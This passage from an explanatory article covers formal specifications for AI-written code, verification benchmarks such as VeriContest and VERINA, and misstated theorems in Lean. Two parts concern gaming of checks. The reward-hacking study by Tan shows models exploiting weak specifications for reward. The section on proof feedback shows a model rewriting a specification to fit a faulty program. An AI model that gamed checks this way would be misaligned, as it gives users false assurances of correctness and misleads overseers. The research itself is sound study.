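Xie and colleagues also asked ten models to write the specifications from the problem descriptions. GPT-5.5 did best, but only 57.2 percent of its specifications were correct on the first attempt, compared with 97.5 percent of its programs. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 95.4 percent of the programs correctly but only 27.2 percent of the specifications. Contest descriptions are usually complete, so missing information explains little of this gap. The models apparently interpreted the problems correctly but often failed to express them as formal rules, in a notation that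 is probably rare in their training data. They also could not test and revise their work.

As with task 294, a specification that misreads the request can still get a perfect score if the tests share the misreading.

### Lahiri's case for intent formalization

Lahiri argues that models now write code faster than people can review it, and that the code often looks right when it isn't. The proposed remedy is intent formalization, which means automatically translating an informal request into specifications that software can check. These specifications range from partial to complete:

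- **Tests** give the expected output for particular inputs.
- **Code contracts** are rules, such as "no repeats", that software checks whenever the program runs.
- **Logical contracts** are rules that a proof tool establishes for all inputs.
- **Domain-specific languages** allow specifications so complete that software can generate the program from them. A system called 3DGen has produced programs this way for reading 20 standard network formats.

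A developer can begin with a few tests where a misunderstanding is most likely, and use proofs only where a failure would be serious. Partial specifications can also be useful. In a collection of real bugs from large Java projects, rules that models wrote from descriptions caught one bug in eight.

The argument depends on specifications being easier to check than programs, since Lahiri accepts that only the user can say whether a specification is right. In VeriContest, the median specification has 26 lines and the median program has 33, so reading the specification instead of the program would save little effort. The saving could be larger in big systems, where one well-chosen rule about a whole module can replace hundreds of rules about its functions.

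Experts can also miss a weak specification. GPT-4 wrote one for finding the elements that two lists share, and expert reviewers rated it strong. It required every output element to be in both lists but didn't require every shared element to be in the output. An empty list therefore passed, as it had under the first rules for removing duplicates. An automated check with altered outputs found the gap.

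### Showing users concrete behavior

Users may find it easier to judge an example than a rule. Lahiri and colleagues developed TiCoder, which has a model write several programs and tests for a request. TiCoder favors tests that some of the programs pass and others fail, and the user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined" to each. It then discards the programs that conflict with the answers.

In one example, a user asks for the shared elements of two lists. The user approves a test in which [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] give [2, 3], but rejects one in which [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] give [2, 2]. These answers establish that the output should list each shared element only once, and the user never has to read a formal rule.

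In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of correct judgments about AI-written code from 40 to 84 percent. Participants also reported less mental effort. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, so the benefit may differ in a large project.

For the duplicates request, asking whether 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 should become 1, 3, 4 would be enough. Semantic collapse can keep TiCoder, like ClarifyGPT, from finding this question, but TiCoder still has an advantage because it shows the user an output. A user who sees 1, 2, 3, 4 can reject it even if every program returns it. This works only if the example contains a repeated number, since both readings leave 1, 2, 3 unchanged.

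Approved examples can also filter formal specifications. If the user confirms that 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 3, 4, software can discard any specification that rejects this output. The remaining specifications may still differ on cases the user hasn't seen.

### Whether generated specifications match the requirements

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (October 2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues tested what happens when a model writes a specification after seeing a program that may be wrong. They collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for 500 contest problems; 500 of the programs were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote specifications with their thinking modes turned off, and the proof tool Frama-C tried to prove that each program met its specification.

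The researchers compared three basic prompts on the correct programs. The first contained only the code, the second the written requirement and the code, and the third the requirement and the function's signature (its name, inputs and output type). The table gives success rates in percent, where success means that Frama-C completed the proof.

| Model | Code only | Requirement and code | Requirement and signature |
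|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 36.6 | 25.2 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.8 | 14.6 | 8.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16.8 | 15.6 | 9.2 |

Adding the requirement never helped, and it clearly hurt GPT-5.5. One problem starts with a single cell, adds all the neighboring cells at each stage, and asks how many cells there are after n stages. The correct program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it copied this formula into the specification, as it would have copied a wrong one, and the proof was immediate. When it also saw the requirement, it described the stage-by-stage growth, and Frama-C couldn't prove that the formula matched. This second specification therefore counted as a failure, even though it was closer to what the problem asked for.

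For the incorrect programs, the models received the requirement and the code but were not told that the code was wrong. Success now meant that the specification matched the requirement and the proof failed. Wang and colleagues judged the match by running each specification on up to 40 test cases.

| Model | Matched the requirement (%) | Accepted the wrong program (%) | Accepted because it followed the program's error | Accepted because it was too weak |
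|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0 | 3.7 | 27 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 24.6 | 9.2 | 48 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3 | 7.6 | 36 | 33 |

The last two columns count programs out of 903. The rest of the specifications had invalid syntax, described the wrong behavior or were too hard to classify. The tests couldn't classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, so its 26 percent may be too low.

The two tables together show how much a completed proof is worth. With the requirement and the code, GPT-5.5's specifications accepted 25.2 percent of the correct programs and 3.7 percent of the wrong ones. If half of all programs are correct, the share of accepted programs that are correct is

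25.2 / (25.2 + 3.7) ≈ 87%

The same calculation gives about 61 percent for GPT-5.4-mini, only a little above the initial 50 percent. The false acceptance rates are also low partly because Frama-C rarely completed a proof for a program with loops. Among programs without loops, GPT-5.4-mini's specifications accepted 55 percent of the correct programs and 33 percent of the wrong ones.

Reasoning in ordinary language worked better. On a subset of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 used HoarePrompt, a method in which the model describes the program's state step by step in words and then judges whether the program meets the requirement. It accepted 87.5 percent of the correct programs and 6.4 percent of the wrong ones, but gave no proof for its judgments.

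### How proof feedback can favor a faulty program

A failed proof can mean that the program is wrong, that the specification is wrong, or that both are right but the tool needs more help. Frama-C's error message doesn't show which of these happened. If the model may change only the specification, it can make a wrong program pass only by changing the specification to fit the program.

Suppose a user wants to remove all copies of any repeated number, but the program keeps one copy of each. A model correctly specifies that no number repeated in the input may appear in the output, so the proof fails. The model then changes the rule to require every input number to appear exactly once in the output, and the proof succeeds. The specification now describes the error, and the user receives a proof that the faulty program is correct.

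Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this with a workflow called RULER. The model first works out the expected behavior from the requirement alone, before it sees the code. It then writes a specification and revises it using Frama-C's feedback. After each round, a model acting as judge decides whether to stop, and it can end the process even if the proof has failed.

Across the three models, RULER raised success from 18.5 to 24.3 percent on correct programs and from 25.0 to 29.5 percent on incorrect ones. The separate first step had little effect without the revisions. For the incorrect programs, the share of GPT-5.5's specifications that matched the requirements peaked after one round of revision and then fell, which suggests that the judge often failed to identify good specifications.

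### Programs proved against a given specification

Models are much better at proving programs correct when someone else supplies the specification. In vericoding, a model receives a formal specification and writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on this task. Together, the models solved 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. The best single model in each language solved 67.5, 30.9 and 17.9 percent.

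Scores on similar benchmarks have since risen sharply:

- **VERINA:** The best first-attempt score that the benchmark's creators reported in 2025 was 4.9 percent. By October 2026, a system running Anthropic's Fable 5 had settled all 189 tasks, according to Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*.
- **VeriContest:** GPT-5.5 proved 13.8 percent of the given programs correct on its first attempt in the tests by Xie and colleagues. In October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems from an earlier version of the benchmark, at a median cost of $1.20 each.

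Part of the improvement comes from feedback. *Eureka* (2026) compares results on VERINA. General models proved at most 19.6 percent of tasks even with 128 independent attempts, while agents that revised their proofs using Lean's messages proved at least 84.7 percent. This feedback is safe because the specification is fixed. Serbanuta and colleagues let agents fill in only the proof, and software confirmed that nothing else had changed.

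Ganguly and colleagues generated new specifications for programs translated from Rust, but their system proved only 52.7 percent of a sample of 2,000 within 30 minutes each.

None of these scores measures whether the specification was right. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9 percent had specifications that were too weak and another 15 percent had specifications poorly translated from another language. The proofs in these solutions were valid, but for a different task from the one intended.

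Benchmark specifications can also contradict their programs. A VERINA task counts as settled when a system proves either the stated theorem or its negation. An earlier system, Aristotle, settled 183 tasks, proving 160 of the theorems and disproving the other 23. Each disproof shows that the program and specification conflict, but not which of them is wrong.

A weak specification does more harm when a model trains on it. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded models for Dafny programs that passed verification, and the average reward rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent. Much of this gain came from reward hacking, in which the models exploited gaps in the specifications instead of solving the problems. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks, a new round of training raised the pass rate from 9.7 to 31.1 percent.

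### Misstated theorems

Mathematicians face the same problem when they translate a conjecture into Lean. Lean's natural numbers start at zero, so a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't require positive numbers is false. A model could give a valid disproof of that version with 0³ + 1³ = 1³, but it would have no bearing on Fermat's theorem.

Such errors are common in research mathematics. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, in which contributors have corrected 291 misstatements. More than 80 percent of these arose in translating originals that were clearly worded. In other cases, the original left out a condition or was mistaken.

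*h1* (2026) describes two conjectures in graph theory, the study of networks of points and connections. The developers of an automated prover had to correct the Lean versions of both conjectures before the prover settled them. One version used a quantity calculated from a graph when it should have been calculated from the graph's complement, which has connections exactly where the original has none. Lean would have accepted a proof of the uncorrected statement without indicating that it concerned the wrong graph.

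Sometimes the original problem statement is too vague to show which theorem its author meant. On January 4, 2026, Kevin Barreto announced that Aristotle had solved Problem 728 on a website that collects problems by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains that the site's wording was vague and that the proof settled one version of the problem, possibly not the intended one. Erdős died in 1996, so nobody could ask him. On January 6, Aristotle produced another proof, and mathematicians then considered the problem fully resolved.

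Contributors to the Lean collection look for misstatements much as software researchers look for weak specifications. More than a third of the entries are supporting statements, many of them simple facts that should hold if the definitions are right. Automated provers also try to prove and disprove the conjectures, and when people examine the successes, most reveal a misstatement.

Fixing the statement before anyone tries to prove it also helps. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, used the collection's existing statement with only technical changes, so the prover could not choose an easier theorem.

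Attempts to write a formal statement can also improve the original informal one. Erdős problem 978 asks whether a polynomial of degree k has infinitely many values not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. For k = 5, the answer would trivially be no if every value were divisible by 8, the cube of 2. After several attempts to state the problem in Lean, the informal version gained a condition that rules out such cases, along with two restrictions on k.
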